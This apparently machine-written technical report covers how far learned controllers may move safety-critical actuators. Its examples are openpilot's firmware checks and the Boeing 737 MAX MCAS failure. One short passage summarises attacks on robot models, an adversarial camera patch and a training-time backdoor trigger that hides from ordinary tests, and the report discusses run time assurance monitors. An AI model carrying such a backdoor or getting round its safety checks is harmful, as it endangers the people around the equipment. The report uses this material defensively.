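# How far a learned model may move a safety-critical actuator: setting and checking the limits

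## What a limit on a learned controller is, and what it costs

A learned controller is a control program whose behaviour comes at least partly from training on data, rather than from rules an engineer wrote. Such programs can dose insulin, steer cars and run cooling plants, and in some of these uses they do better than earlier, simpler programs. But they move physical equipment, so a wrong output can injure someone. Designers therefore limit how far the learned part may move the equipment. The limit restricts the model when it is right as well as when it is wrong, so designers must decide how much benefit to give up for how much protection.

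### The control loop

Automatic control runs in a loop. A sensor measures the state of the plant, which is the system being controlled, such as a reactor, a vehicle or a human body. A controller uses the measurement to compute a command, and an actuator, such as a pump, a valve, a steering motor or the control surface of a wing, carries it out. The plant responds and the sensor measures its new state, so each command affects the state from which the next one starts. Li, Yang and colleagues (2021) argue in *Robustness and Consistency in Linear Quadratic Control with Untrusted Predictions* that control is harder than the caching and purchasing problems that earlier theory treated because a mistake at one step can grow and spread to all later steps.

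A learned model in a control loop may either predict something the controller uses, such as power demand over the next hour or the position of an obstacle, or issue the command itself. *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2020), a set of recommendations on verification, advises against linking a learned component directly to the actuator, and pairs the component with a "governor" that keeps its output within a permitted range. A model that only predicts is still a danger, because a controller that follows a forecast exactly turns a bad forecast into a bad command. Li and colleagues note that the resulting cost can then grow without bound.

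Run time assurance is a common arrangement for models that issue commands, and *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) is a tutorial on it. A primary controller produces the desired command, and a separate mechanism passes it on or alters it before it reaches the actuator. The mechanism does not depend on what is inside the primary controller, so engineers need not verify the mechanism again when the model grows or changes. Many designs also contain a trusted controller, a simple program that engineers have checked and whose output serves as a reference for the model or replaces the model's. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), a survey of learned robotics, warns that the model and the check share data, so an out-of-date estimate of the plant's state can mislead both.

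### Why a good average score does not settle safety

Training normally selects the model with the lowest average error over a set of examples. *On the Safety of Machine Learning* (Varshney and Alemzadeh, 2016) is an early account of why this is not enough. The examples may not match the conditions the system will meet, and there may be no way to find out what those conditions are. Even if they match, rare situations contribute few examples or none, and in those situations the model's output depends on assumptions built into its design. A low average error over many cases also doesn't guarantee a low error in the few that a particular patient or passenger meets. Finally, the error that training minimises is the distance between the model's output and a target value, which need not correspond to injury.

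A model with a low average error can still occasionally make a very large one. Suppose a model sets a heater, and its setting is off by 0.1 degrees on 9,999 steps and by 30 degrees on one. Its average error is about 0.1 degrees. A second model that is always off by half a degree has an average error nearly five times as large but never overheats anything. Real failures can be about this rare. Varshney and Alemzadeh cite a car in automated mode that failed to brake for a tall white truck under a bright sky, causing the first known death in over 130 million miles of driving with that system. It takes a very large number of hours to show by testing alone that such an event is rare enough.

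Some training methods cap average harm as well as average error. This is an improvement, but Gao and colleagues point out that a cap on expected total harm still allows a disaster in any single run.

Attackers can also cause errors deliberately, and the error rate in ordinary use doesn't measure that risk. Gao and colleagues review one attack in which a small visual patch, placed in view of a robot's camera, cut its task success rate by up to 100% in simulation. In another, the attacker tampers with training so that a trigger sets off a chosen sequence of actions. This worked in 58.4% of attempts on average, across simulated and real robots. The model can behave normally until the trigger appears, so ordinary tests may not reveal the tampering. A designer who wants to guard against such attacks has to assume that the model may produce any output, and work out what the rest of the system would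 do in response.

### Forms that a limit can take

Most of the limits in use belong to one of six kinds, and real systems often combine several.

- A cap on size sets the largest command that the model may issue.
- A cap on rate sets how much the command may change in a given time.
- A running budget limits how far the model may depart from the trusted controller in total over a window of time.
- A switch takes control from the model and gives it to the trusted controller when a monitored condition fails.
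- A safety filter changes the model's command as little as it can while keeping the plant in a safe set of states.
- A trust parameter is a number from 0 to 1 that weights the model's prediction in the final command.

An authority limit is a fixed cap on the size, rate or total of what a component may command. The usual way to enforce one is clamping, which changes any command outside the limit to the nearest allowed value. If the permitted range is −1 to 1, a command of 3 becomes 1, and a command of 0.4 stays the same.

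A cap on each command, whether described as a limit on the size of the adjustment or on the setting's rate of change, does not limit the heater's setting itself. Suppose that a thermostat, the trusted controller here, would hold a room at 20 degrees, and that a model may raise or lower the setting by at most 2 degrees a step. If a faulty model commands a rise of 50 degrees, the clamp reduces it to 2, which causes only mild discomfort. But if the model repeats the command, the setting rises another 2 degrees each time, and after ten steps it stands at 40. Each adjustment stays within the limit, but the adjustments add up.

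One easy repair is to limit the setting itself to a range, say 16 to 24 degrees. Another is to add a running budget of 6 degrees over ten steps, which a model pushing steadily upward uses up at the third step. If the budget refills after ten steps, though, the model can add another 6 degrees in the next ten. A refilling budget therefore keeps the total down only if the plant gets rid of the earlier excess before the refill.

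Switches and safety filters work from the state of the plant rather than from the command alone. Near the edge of the safe region, a switch replaces the model's command outright, while a filter of the type that *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) describes solves a small optimisation problem at each cycle to find the safe command closest to the model's. Both have to act before the harm occurs, and often well before. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour, when no command can prevent the crash. The safe region must therefore exclude such states. For a car that can brake at a constant rate *a*, the highest safe speed at distance *d* from the wall is √(2*ad*), so at a quarter of the distance the car may go only half as fast.

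A trust parameter λ mixes two answers, with weight λ on the model and 1 − λ on the trusted controller, so a larger λ means more trust in the model. (Li and colleagues use this convention, but in *Learning-Augmented Algorithms*, Zhao, Tang and colleagues (2026) let a smaller λ stand for more trust.) A low weight scales the model's error down without capping it. If the thermostat's answer is 20 degrees and a broken model outputs 1,000, a weight of 0.1 on the model produces a setting of 118. *Learning-Augmented Online Control for Decarbonizing Water Infrastructures* (2025) proves that when the model may be arbitrarily bad, no fixed weight above zero can guarantee a finite bound on the damage. Li and colleagues prove a finite bound for a weighted controller, but they assume that the predictions stay within a fixed range, which in practice something like a clamp has to enforce.

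### The two measures of the trade-off

The effect of a limit can be described by the benefit lost when the model is right and the worst harm still possible when the model is as bad as it can be. Both are measurable, at least in principle, and a designer who reports only one leaves out information needed to choose the limit.

Suppose a cold front is coming and the heater's setting should rise by 8 degrees, which the model predicts correctly but the thermostat does not. The table compares how far the setting still falls short of that rise with the largest unwanted rise a faulty model could cause in ten steps.

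| Limit | Missing when a rise of 8 degrees is right | Worst unwanted rise in ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| Model ignored | 8 degrees | 0 degrees |
| 2 degrees a step, budget of 6 over ten steps | 2 degrees | 6 degrees |
| 2 degrees a step | none, but it takes four steps instead of one | 20 degrees |
| No limit | none | whatever the heater can reach |

Research on learning-augmented algorithms, which use predictions that may be wrong, formally defines the same pair. It divides the algorithm's cost by the lowest cost achievable with full knowledge of the future. Zhao and colleagues define consistency as the bound on this ratio when the prediction is exact, and robustness as the bound over all predictions, however wrong. Lower is better for both, and 1 is perfect. Of the two extreme controllers in the work of Li and colleagues, the one that fully trusts its predictions has a consistency of 1 but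 no finite robustness, while the one that ignores them has finite robustness but gains nothing from a good forecast.

The two ratios give little information about the cases in between, which are most of the cases a working system meets. According to *On Tradeoffs in Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (2025), some algorithms with the best possible combination of the two are brittle, meaning that an arbitrarily small error in the prediction can drop them from the good bound straight to the bad one. It is therefore also worth checking how fast any design's performance falls as the model gets slightly worse. The ratios also measure cost rather than injury, and a controller can use twice the necessary energy without endangering anyone.

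In a running system, the lost benefit often appears as needless interventions, in which the limit overrides a model that would have done no harm. Hobbs and colleagues suggest several ways to measure them: how long the backup holds control, how much it changes the command, how early it acts and how large a region it leaves to the primary controller. Their main example is the system that pulls an F-16 fighter out of a dive when the aircraft is about to hit the ground. This system overrides a human pilot rather than a learned model, but its designers also had to choose where to set the limit. In a 1995 study, pilots flew toward the ground and pulled up when they felt they had to. The designers used the results to set a margin of 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment to pull up, and counted any earlier automatic recovery as a nuisance.

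One pilot said that a single false recovery would probably lead pilots to turn the system off, and it would then prevent no collisions. The requirements therefore ranked "do not interfere" above preventing collisions. Lift doors need the opposite priority, because a door that closes on a person is far worse than one that reopens for no reason.

A limit can also reduce a controller's benefit without improving safety. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation* (2026) compared two protections for learned programs that keep small drones apart when satellite navigation is unreliable. Filtering the programs' commands brought no measurable gain in safety. Correcting their inputs, so that each program acted on a worst-case estimate of where the other aircraft were, cut near mid-air collisions by 90%. The paper attributes the filter's result to its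 judging one step at a time, which led it to reject manoeuvres that resolved a conflict over several steps. This is one comparison in one task, and a filter that looked further ahead might have done better. But it shows that a stricter limit isn't necessarily safer, so the protection a limit gives needs measuring too.

### How the plant changes the harm

A number such as "2 degrees a step" means little by itself, because the same command can be trivial in one plant and fatal in another.

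How much error a designer can tolerate depends largely on whether the effect can be undone. An overheated room cools when someone opens a window, so a fairly large error is tolerable there if somebody notices it. *GlucOS* (Venugopalan, Vijayanand and colleagues, 2024), which describes a design for an insulin system, stresses that a delivered dose of insulin cannot be removed from the body. Where effects are permanent or wear off slowly, the total over time matters more than any single command, and a cap on each command gives the least protection.

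In a fast plant, such as a car at motorway speed, harm can occur before a person or a monitor has reacted, so the limit has to be tight enough to prevent it without their help. A slow plant leaves time to intervene, but the controller may have issued many wrong commands before the effect of the first one shows up at the sensor.

In some plants, moving the actuator in one direction is always safe. *Safe Supervisory Control of Soft Robot Actuators* (2022) deals with robot parts that move when heated, where less electrical power always means a lower temperature. Its supervisor only needs to compute the largest safe power at each moment, because any command below that won't cause overheating. A heater limit can be one-sided for the same reason. A tight cap on increases and a loose one on decreases sacrifices little performance, though decreases also need a floor in a house whose pipes can freeze.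 Steering has no safe side, because a turn in either direction can be wrong.

Even doing nothing can be unsafe. Gao and colleagues give the example of a legged robot that freezes mid-stride and falls over. Before choosing to clamp a command to zero or switch the model off, a designer has to know what the plant does when the commands stop.

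## A neural network that steers a car within fixed limits: openpilot

openpilot is open-source driver-assistance software from the company comma.ai. It keeps a car in its lane and at a distance from the vehicle ahead, while the driver watches the road and remains responsible. A neural network takes camera images and plans the path that the car should follow. Further code converts the path into commands for the steering, the accelerator and the brakes. According to *opendbc*, comma.ai's project for connecting to cars, most cars since 2016 can accept such commands electronically, because they have lane keeping and adaptive cruise control from the factory. openpilot replaces those features and sends its own messages over the car's data bus.

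Every command first passes through a separate microcontroller, which comma.ai calls the panda. Its firmware compares each message with fixed rules and blocks any that break them. It doesn't process images or plan a path. This arrangement is an example of run time assurance.

Two requirements underlie the rules. Under comma.ai's *Safety* document, the driver must be able to retake control immediately by pressing the brake or the cancel button, and the car must not change its path too quickly for the driver to react safely. comma.ai arrived at these through a hazard analysis, which works through possible faults and their consequences. (NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, sponsored a similar study of a generic lane-centring system.)

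### The checks, in order

The firmware sends nothing to the car until the software selects a safety mode. *Understanding the openpilot Safety Model*, a comma.ai blog post, describes a variable that then determines whether openpilot's control messages may pass. Turning on cruise control sets the variable, and pressing the brake or cancelling cruise control clears it. Once it is cleared, the firmware blocks every steering, accelerator and brake command until the driver engages the system again. Pressing the accelerator originally cleared it too, but comma.ai made this optional because General Motors and Tesla systems let the driver accelerate while they are engaged. This check is a switch, but it returns control to the driver rather than to a trusted controller.

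comma.ai generally limits acceleration to 2 m/s² and braking to 3.5 m/s². The braking limit matches ISO 15622, the international standard for adaptive cruise control, and is less than half of what good tyres can deliver on a dry road. The code for General Motors cars allows 4 m/s² of braking, because a car going downhill may need a stronger command to slow by the same amount, and the planner is meant to keep the two-second average within 3.5 m/s². For Toyotas, comma.ai chose a lower acceleration limit of 1.5 m/s². ISO 15622 also limits jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. batpilot's *hyundai longitudinal tuning*, a page from a modified version of openpilot, gives the jerk limit for braking as 5 m/s³ at speeds below 5 m/s and 2.5 m/s³ at speeds above 20 m/s.

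On many cars the steering command is a torque, the twisting force that the motor should add. The checks limit both the torque and how much it can change from one command to the next. In the published code for Toyotas, the maximum torque is 1,500 units and each command may raise it by up to 15, so reaching the maximum takes at least one second. Each command may lower it by up to 25, so it can return to zero in 0.6 seconds. The General Motors code also lets torque fall faster than it builds, with about 0.9 seconds to reach the maximum and 0.6 to return to zero. These numbers come from the program that sends the commands, which limits its own output, so the firmware should have nothing to block in normal operation.

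The steering command must also decrease when the driver resists. In the General Motors code, one number sets how hard the driver may push before the reduction starts, and another sets how steeply the permitted command then falls. comma.ai aims for the driver to need less than 3 newton-metres of extra torque to correct the steering, roughly what a 1.7 kg weight hung on the rim of the wheel would produce. On Toyotas, the code limits the difference between the commanded torque and the torque at the motor to 350 of the 1,500 units.

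Other cars take a steering angle instead of a torque. A fixed cap on the angle works badly, because the same angle produces more sideways acceleration at higher speed. A car that follows a bend of radius *r* at speed *v* accelerates sideways at *v*²/*r*. Limiting this to 3 m/s² requires a radius of at least 33 m at 10 m/s and 300 m at 30 m/s.

An older set of checks for Ford cars allowed the software to command curves no tighter than 50 m in radius. At 30 m/s, a 50 m curve would need a sideways acceleration of 18 m/s², far more than tyres can supply, so this cap alone gave no protection on a motorway. Above 10 m/s, a further check kept the commanded curve close to the one the car was following. At 30 m/s, the permitted difference between the two was equivalent to 1.8 m/s² of sideways acceleration.

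In 2025 comma.ai redesigned the checks for Teslas around a constant maximum sideways acceleration and jerk at all speeds. The release notes for *openpilot 0.9.9* announce the same change for Ford, Nissan and some Toyota cars, and describe the resulting steering as capable and smooth at every speed. Limiting the car's motion allows large steering angles in a car park but only small ones on a motorway, which a single cap on the steering angle cannot do.

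### How far the car moves before the driver reacts

comma.ai bases its steering limits on ISO 11270, the standard for lane-keeping assistance. In ISO's *Intelligent transport systems* (2014), the largest sideways acceleration that the system may cause is 3 m/s². Sideways jerk, averaged over half a second, should stay within 5 m/s³. The wording makes the acceleration limit mandatory and the jerk limit a recommendation.

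Under these limits, maximum steering takes 0.9 seconds to move the car 1 m sideways, according to the *Safety* document. A car 1.9 m wide in the middle of a 3.5 m lane has 0.8 m of room on each side, so moving 1 m takes it over the line.

comma.ai's figure lies between the results of two simple calculations. If the sideways acceleration jumps straight to 3 m/s², the car moves ½ × 3 × *t*² metres in *t* seconds and reaches 1 m after √(2/3), or 0.82 seconds. If the acceleration instead builds up steadily at 5 m/s³, it reaches 3 m/s² after 0.6 seconds, when the car has moved 0.18 m and has a sideways speed of 0.9 m/s. The remaining 0.82 m takes another 0.5 seconds, for a total of 1.1 seconds.

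The averaging in the standard probably explains why. An average jerk of 5 m/s³ over half a second lets the acceleration rise by 2.5 m/s² in that time, and the whole rise can come at once. In the fastest swerve that the standard allows, the acceleration jumps to 2.5 m/s², stays there for half a second and then goes to 3 m/s². The car moves 1 m sideways in 0.88 seconds, which rounds to 0.9. The *Safety* document gives no derivation, so this explanation is inferred from the matching numbers.

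The table extends the calculation to two seconds. It assumes a straight road, a car that responds instantly and a driver who does nothing. The last row uses the rate limit in openpilot's code for Toyotas that accept a steering angle. That limit is about 2 m/s³ at 75 mph.

| How the sideways acceleration reaches 3 m/s² | Time to move 1 m | Distance after 2 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| At once | 0.82 s | 6.0 m |
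| As fast as the half-second average allows | 0.88 s | 5.6 m |
| Steadily, at 5 m/s³ | 1.10 s | 4.4 m |
| Steadily, at 2 m/s³ | 1.44 s | 2.6 m |

The two steady rows have the same maximum acceleration, but the slower build-up gives the driver a third of a second more and leaves the car much closer to its lane after two seconds.

After beginning to react within 0.9 seconds, the driver must also stop the car's sideways movement. In the fastest permitted swerve, the car is moving sideways at about 2.4 m/s when it reaches the 1 m mark. If the driver then steers back with an equal acceleration of 3 m/s², the car travels almost another metre sideways before that movement stops. Steering back with twice the acceleration halves that distance.

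The 0.9 seconds comes from the ISO limits, not from measurements of drivers. In 2018 comma.ai's own target was slightly stricter, giving the driver at least one second after a completely wrong steering command before the car deviates significantly. In driving simulator experiments, drivers typically take an average of two to three seconds to take over after a warning, with wide variation between drivers and situations. These experiments don't match this case exactly, because a driver whose hands are on the wheel feels it turn and may respond sooner, while one who is looking elsewhere gets no warning. Still, if a driver needed two seconds, the fastest permitted swerve would carry the car 5.6 m to one side, which is more than a lane's width. The limit is therefore adequate only for a driver who is already watching and ready to steer.

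### What the limits cost when the network is right

A sideways acceleration limit of 3 m/s² restricts openpilot little on a motorway, where bends are usually much wider than 300 m in radius. On a country road at 20 m/s (45 mph), openpilot cannot follow a bend tighter than about 133 m, even if the network has planned the path perfectly, so the driver has to steer or slow down. Torque caps can restrict steering in other situations, because the same torque turns different cars by different amounts. In the 0.9.9 release, comma.ai raised the low-speed torque for Rivian cars to improve their turns, so the earlier cap had evidently limited how well they turned.

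Inaccurate sensors force a check to be looser, because it has to allow for measurement error to avoid blocking good commands. After comma.ai began averaging the readings from the wheel-speed sensors, it could reduce the tolerance in its steering check for Nissans without blocking more good commands.

The braking limit is a greater disadvantage in an emergency. From 30 m/s, a car braking at the limit of 3.5 m/s² needs about 129 m to stop, while one braking at 8 m/s² needs about 56 m. openpilot relies on the driver and the car's own equipment to brake harder. On Teslas, for example, the factory's automatic emergency braking stays active while openpilot drives.

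### How comma.ai tests the firmware

A limit protects the driver only if the code that enforces it is correct. The safety code is now in opendbc, and comma.ai runs automatic checks on it. One tool searches the C code for common errors and for violations of MISRA C, a set of coding rules for safety-related software in cars. Unit tests check the safety logic for every supported car variant, and comma.ai requires these tests to run every line of that logic. The company also uses mutation testing on the MISRA checker, which means planting faults to see whether the checker catches them. Another test file, of which Qodo hosts a copy, runs the safety code on recorded drives and generated inputs.

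Tests that run every line of the code may still miss some sequences of messages, and they don't show that the limits are right. To check the limits, comma.ai relies on injection testing, in which engineers send the car the worst command the rules permit and observe what it does. This suits a hardover, a fault in which a component commands its actuator to the extreme, because the engineers don't have to wait for the fault to occur by chance.

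comma.ai also restricts what others may change. Anyone can publish a modified version of openpilot, known as a fork. A fork that changes the safety code must keep the full test suite and pass it, and it may not use the openpilot trademark. Versions that weaken driver monitoring or the checks on excessive actuation can get their makers and users banned from comma.ai's servers.

### Whether safety depends on the network

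*Understanding the openpilot Safety Model* claims that no part of openpilot's functional safety, meaning its protection against the effects of faults, depends on the neural network or on anything else that runs on the main device. The post says readers can change the models, user interface, tuning and sensors as they please, provided that they leave the panda and the driver monitoring alone.

The claim is sound for the two requirements that the firmware enforces. If the network were replaced by a program that always demands full left steering, pressing the brake would still cut it off and the caps would still slow the swerve. This argument doesn't depend on how the network was trained or how accurate it is, so it also holds for a tampered model, as long as the tampering doesn't reach the firmware.

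The exception for driver monitoring matters because the first of the three principles in the same post is that the driver must always be paying attention. The code that watches the driver is in openpilot's main software, not the panda firmware. A fault in that code would leave every cap in place, but it could let a driver's inattention go unnoticed, and comma.ai chose the caps for an attentive driver.

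The firmware also relies on a torque limit in the carmaker's steering unit, which normally stops the power-steering motor from overpowering the driver. comma.ai keeps this protection by sending only the messages that the unit accepts for driver assistance. Its engineers once got around the limit in a Prius on a closed airstrip by making the steering unit treat the fast-moving car as if it were parking. This released the high torque meant for low speeds, and they feared that the car would roll over. An outside check could not have made this method safe, because it would have depended on a steering-angle sensor not designed for the purpose. Gao and colleagues' warning about data shared between a model and its check also applies here.

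A steering command can be wrong and still fall within every limit. The firmware has no information about the road ahead, so it cannot distinguish a gentle steering command that follows a bend from one that leads into oncoming traffic. At a sideways acceleration of 0.3 m/s², a tenth of the ISO limit, a car moves 1 m sideways in about 2.6 seconds. The driver has more time to respond than at the full limit, but the error is harder to notice. A series of small permitted commands can also add up to a large movement, as happened with far worse consequences on the Boeing 737 MAX.

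Caps also can't make up for a missing command. If the network fails to detect a stopped lorry, openpilot sends no braking command, and the firmware has nothing to check. comma.ai accepts this limitation in its post, where it tells drivers never to rely on the car to take an action and says that doing nothing is always a safe option in a system of this type.

Doing nothing is safe in openpilot only because a driver is there to take over. A car rounding a curve with a lateral acceleration of 3 m/s² that suddenly loses its steering and runs straight on departs from its lane by 1 m in about 0.82 seconds, the same time as a car that swerves at 3 m/s² on a straight road. comma.ai recognised this problem in its 2018 requirements, which also asked for one second of reaction time after a loss of steering. ISO 11270 likewise requires lane keeping to fade out smoothly when it goes into standby.

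### Rules for assisted steering, and cars without drivers

UN Regulation 79, which covers steering equipment in Europe and many other countries, limits assisted steering in a similar way. For lane keeping in passenger cars, the carmaker declares a maximum sideways acceleration, which may not exceed 3 m/s², and the half-second average of jerk must stay within 5 m/s³. Racelogic's *adas test unr79 max lat acc*, a manual for test equipment, lists minimum speed, maximum speed and maximum sideways acceleration as the settings for the corresponding track test. UN Regulation 171, in force since 2024, covers systems that give the driver sustained help with both steering and speed. It leaves the driver responsible and requires the system to monitor whether the driver is engaged. Both regulations therefore rely, like openpilot, on a person being able to correct whatever the system does.

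Carmakers whose new technology goes beyond existing European Union rules can apply for an exemption, but they must offer other evidence of safety. Tesla's *Article 39*, a page that supports such requests, reports nearly 2 billion miles driven with the company's supervised driving system in 2025, and a rate of major collisions 40–69% lower than for manually driven Teslas with active safety features. These are Tesla's own figures, and they measure the system together with its supervising driver, who may have prevented some collisions. A collision rate is also an average, so unlike a cap it doesn't limit what a single bad command can do.

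Tight limits on braking and steering cannot make a driverless car safe. openpilot can do without hard braking and sharp swerves because the driver can still perform them, but in a driverless car the computer must. A car that must move 2 m sideways to avoid an obstacle takes 1.15 seconds at a lateral acceleration of 3 m/s², and at 30 m/s it travels 35 m in that time. At 8 m/s², close to what dry tyres allow, it takes 0.71 seconds and travels 21 m. A limit that rules out the faster manoeuvre would therefore cause some crashes of the kind it was meant to prevent.

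If the designer raises the cap to 8 m/s², a faulty command can move the car 1 m in half a second, with no driver present to correct it. No fixed cap suits every situation, because a hard swerve is the right response to an obstacle but is dangerous otherwise. The check has to account for the car's position and surroundings, or hand control to a trusted controller that can stop the car, as in the taxiing aircraft example.

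## The Boeing 737 MAX: a limit on each command but not on their sum

The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) of the Boeing 737 MAX was conventional software, with rules written by engineers and not learned from data. This report includes it because its authority limit is one of the best documented to have failed. Boeing capped each MCAS command, but the software had no cap on their sum. Lion Air Flight 610 crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board, and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed near Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, killing all 157.

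### What MCAS was for

A wing stalls, or loses lift, when its angle of attack (the angle at which it meets the air) becomes too large. The 737 MAX has larger engines than its predecessor, mounted higher and farther forward. Near a stall and in tight turns, they make the control column lighter to pull than regulations allow. The US aviation regulator, the FAA (2020), explains that MCAS restored the required feel by moving the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down.

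Pilots raise or lower the nose by pulling or pushing the column, which moves the elevators, hinged surfaces on the stabilizer. They move the stabilizer itself to trim the aircraft, so that it holds its attitude without a constant pull or push. If the stabilizer is far enough out of position, even a hard pull on the column cannot make up for it. The stabilizer's full travel is 17.1 degrees. A cockpit scale shows its position in one-degree units, with 0 at the nose-down end. MCAS moved the stabilizer at 0.27 degrees per second.

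### How the limit rose from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees

Boeing first analysed the hazards of MCAS in a flight simulator in late 2012. According to KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the Indonesian investigators' final report on the Lion Air crash, MCAS was then limited to 0.6 degrees per activation. Boeing tested an unwanted movement of that size and another lasting three seconds, or about 0.8 degrees. It rated both as "major", a category below "hazardous" and "catastrophic".

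In March 2016 Boeing raised the limit to improve the aircraft's behaviour near a stall at low speed. The stabilizer exerts less force when air moves past it slowly, so it has to move farther to have the same effect. The new limit was 2.5 degrees at low speed, falling to 0.65 degrees at high speed.

Boeing revisited the hazard analysis, using simulator trials and engineering calculations, and left the rating at "major". Pilots in the simulator rated an unwanted activation at the new low-speed limit as "minor". The worst case was at high speed, where the limit had barely changed, so Boeing kept its earlier results there. This reasoning is sound for a single activation, but neither of the two hazards that KNKT describes was a series of activations with the pilots trimming in between.

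The simulator trials also left out the sensor fault. Boeing moved the stabilizer directly instead of feeding MCAS a false angle of attack, so the pilots didn't have to deal with the stall warning and the conflicting airspeed and altitude readings that the fault would also cause.

The higher limit also made the pilots' reaction time more important. At 0.27 degrees per second, the stabilizer moves 0.6 degrees in 2.2 seconds, which hardly gives a pilot time to respond, but it takes 9.3 seconds to move 2.5 degrees. AirlineGeeks' *U.S. House Condemns Boeing, FAA in 737 MAX Disasters*, an article on the House committee's investigation, reports that Boeing assumed a response in about four seconds, although a response in its own simulator tests had taken more than ten. The stabilizer moves 1.1 degrees in four seconds and the full 2.5 within ten.

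The "major" rating also affected how closely others examined the function. AirInsight quotes the Lion Air report's conclusion that this rating did not require Boeing to analyse the failure more rigorously. *MAX’s Return Delayed by FAA Reevaluation of 737 Safety Procedures*, a pilots' forum thread, reproduces a news story on another of the report's findings, that Boeing did not update its safety assessment in time for the FAA to reassess the change.

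The Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international panel of regulators, similarly found that the certification documents contained no evaluation of MCAS as a complete function (quoted by Reuters). The panel also found that the FAA had too little awareness of MCAS to assess it properly (AIN, *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report*, 2019). The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure blamed both Boeing's technical assumptions and the FAA's oversight in *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020).

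### How one sensor caused repeated commands

The 737 MAX has an angle-of-attack sensor on each side, but on any one flight the original MCAS used only the one connected to the flight control computer in charge. MCAS could act only when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps retracted. If the sensor gave a false high reading under those conditions, this sequence followed.

1. MCAS moved the stabilizer nose-down by up to the limit, starting from wherever the stabilizer was.
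2. A pilot pressed the trim switches on the control wheel, which stopped MCAS and moved the stabilizer back.
3. When the pilot released the switches, MCAS reset.
4. Five seconds later, if the reading was still high, MCAS issued a new command with the full limit available again.

Boeing assumed that pilots would trim all the way back to balance each time, so that every activation would start from the same position. Any shortfall carried over to the next activation. If MCAS moves the stabilizer 2.5 degrees and the pilot reverses only 1.5, each cycle leaves it one degree further out, and after five cycles it is five degrees out. The toy heater's setting climbs in the same way, but here the pilot's own correction allowed MCAS to move the stabilizer by the full amount again.

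Pulling the column back on a 737 normally stops the stabilizer from moving nose-down. MCAS had to work while a pilot was pulling, so Boeing disabled this older protection whenever MCAS was active. The pilots' remaining defence was a pair of switches that cut power to the trim motor.

### The Lion Air flight

The left sensor on the Lion Air aircraft read about 21 degrees too high because a repair shop had miscalibrated it. An engineer installed it the day before the crash. On the next flight MCAS activated repeatedly, but the crew used the cutout switches and landed safely. Neither that crew's manuals nor those of the crew that crashed mentioned MCAS. Because of a software error, the alert for disagreeing sensors worked only on aircraft with an optional display, which Lion Air had not bought.

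On the morning of the accident, the crew retracted the flaps about two minutes after take-off. Within ten seconds, the automatic trim had moved the stabilizer from 6.1 to 3.8 units. The crew extended the flaps again, then retracted them about three minutes later. Over about the next five minutes, MCAS activated 21 times, and the crew trimmed back each time. The recorded stabilizer positions stayed between about 4.5 and 6.3 units, and the captain held the aircraft near 5,000 feet.

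Those 21 activations lasted about 96 seconds in total, by KNKT's timings. At 0.27 degrees per second, that adds up to roughly 26 degrees of nose-down movement, ten times the limit for one activation and more than the stabilizer's whole travel. The crew reversed almost all of it, although their trim switches moved the stabilizer more slowly than MCAS did. In one case, MCAS moved it 1.5 units in six seconds, and the captain took eight seconds to move it back 1.6 units.

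The captain then handed control to the first officer without mentioning the constant need to trim. The stabilizer was at 5.4 units. The table shows the next four activations.

| Start (UTC) | MCAS trims nose-down | Stabilizer afterwards | First officer trims nose-up | Pull on the column |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23:31:00 | 8 seconds | 3.4 units | 1 second | not given |
| 23:31:15 | 3 seconds | 2.9 units | 5 seconds | 65 pounds |
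| 23:31:27 | 8 seconds | 1.3 units | 2 seconds | 82 pounds |
| 23:31:43 | 4 seconds | 0.3 units | 2 seconds | 93 pounds |

The stabilizer had moved 5.1 degrees in 47 seconds, twice the limit for one activation and more than eight times the limit in the first hazard analysis. It was 0.3 degrees from the end of its travel, and the aircraft was descending at more than 10,000 feet a minute. The first officer's pull reached 103 pounds (about 46 kg). US certification rules allow at most 75 pounds for a brief two-handed pull in controllability tests. MCAS activated once more, a second before the flight data recording ended.

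Boeing's simulator pilots had countered a single activation with the elevators alone. The FAA concluded that crews could not do so after several.

After this crash, the FAA ordered a revised emergency procedure for pilots and told Boeing to address the software. The previous Lion Air crew had landed safely, which the FAA took as evidence that an average crew could handle the fault. The Ethiopian Airlines crash followed just over four months later, and the FAA then grounded the aircraft. By the time it published its summary in 2020, the FAA had concluded that false data from a single sensor activated MCAS in both accidents, although the Ethiopian investigation was still open.

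### Three limits in place of one

The redesigned software keeps the cap of 2.5 degrees on an activation and adds three further limits.

The new MCAS compares the readings of the two sensors. If they differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a set time, the software turns off MCAS and the related speed-trim function for the rest of the flight. Boeing chose 5.5 degrees to allow for the sensors' tolerances and for brief differences in airflow between the two sides of the fuselage. The Lion Air sensors differed by almost four times as much. But if the computers detect that a sensor's circuit has failed, MCAS continues with the other sensor alone. The FAA accepts this because it considers a second independent failure on the same flight extremely improbable.

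MCAS may also activate only once for each period of high angle of attack. Pilots can pause it with the trim switches, but any movement it commands afterwards counts toward the same 2.5 degrees. This running total resets only when the measured angle falls well below the threshold, which indicates that the aircraft has recovered. The measured angle must also rise from low to high after the flaps are up, so a sensor stuck at a high reading since take-off would not trigger MCAS.

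A faulty sensor could still swing between high and low readings and falsely refill the budget, so the total also needs a limit. The computer compares the stabilizer's position with its position at the first activation. If the difference grows too large, the computer turns off MCAS and speed trim for the rest of the flight. Boeing set the permitted difference so that pilots can always hold the aircraft level with the column alone, without touching the trim or cutout switches. The starting position resets only after one continuous minute on autopilot, or five minutes of manual flight below the MCAS threshold. The FAA does not expect the software to reach this limit, given the other two.

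These changes came from an FAA requirement that safe flight after a stabilizer fault must not depend on how quickly the crew carries out an emergency procedure. openpilot's limits, by contrast, depend on the driver reacting within about a second.

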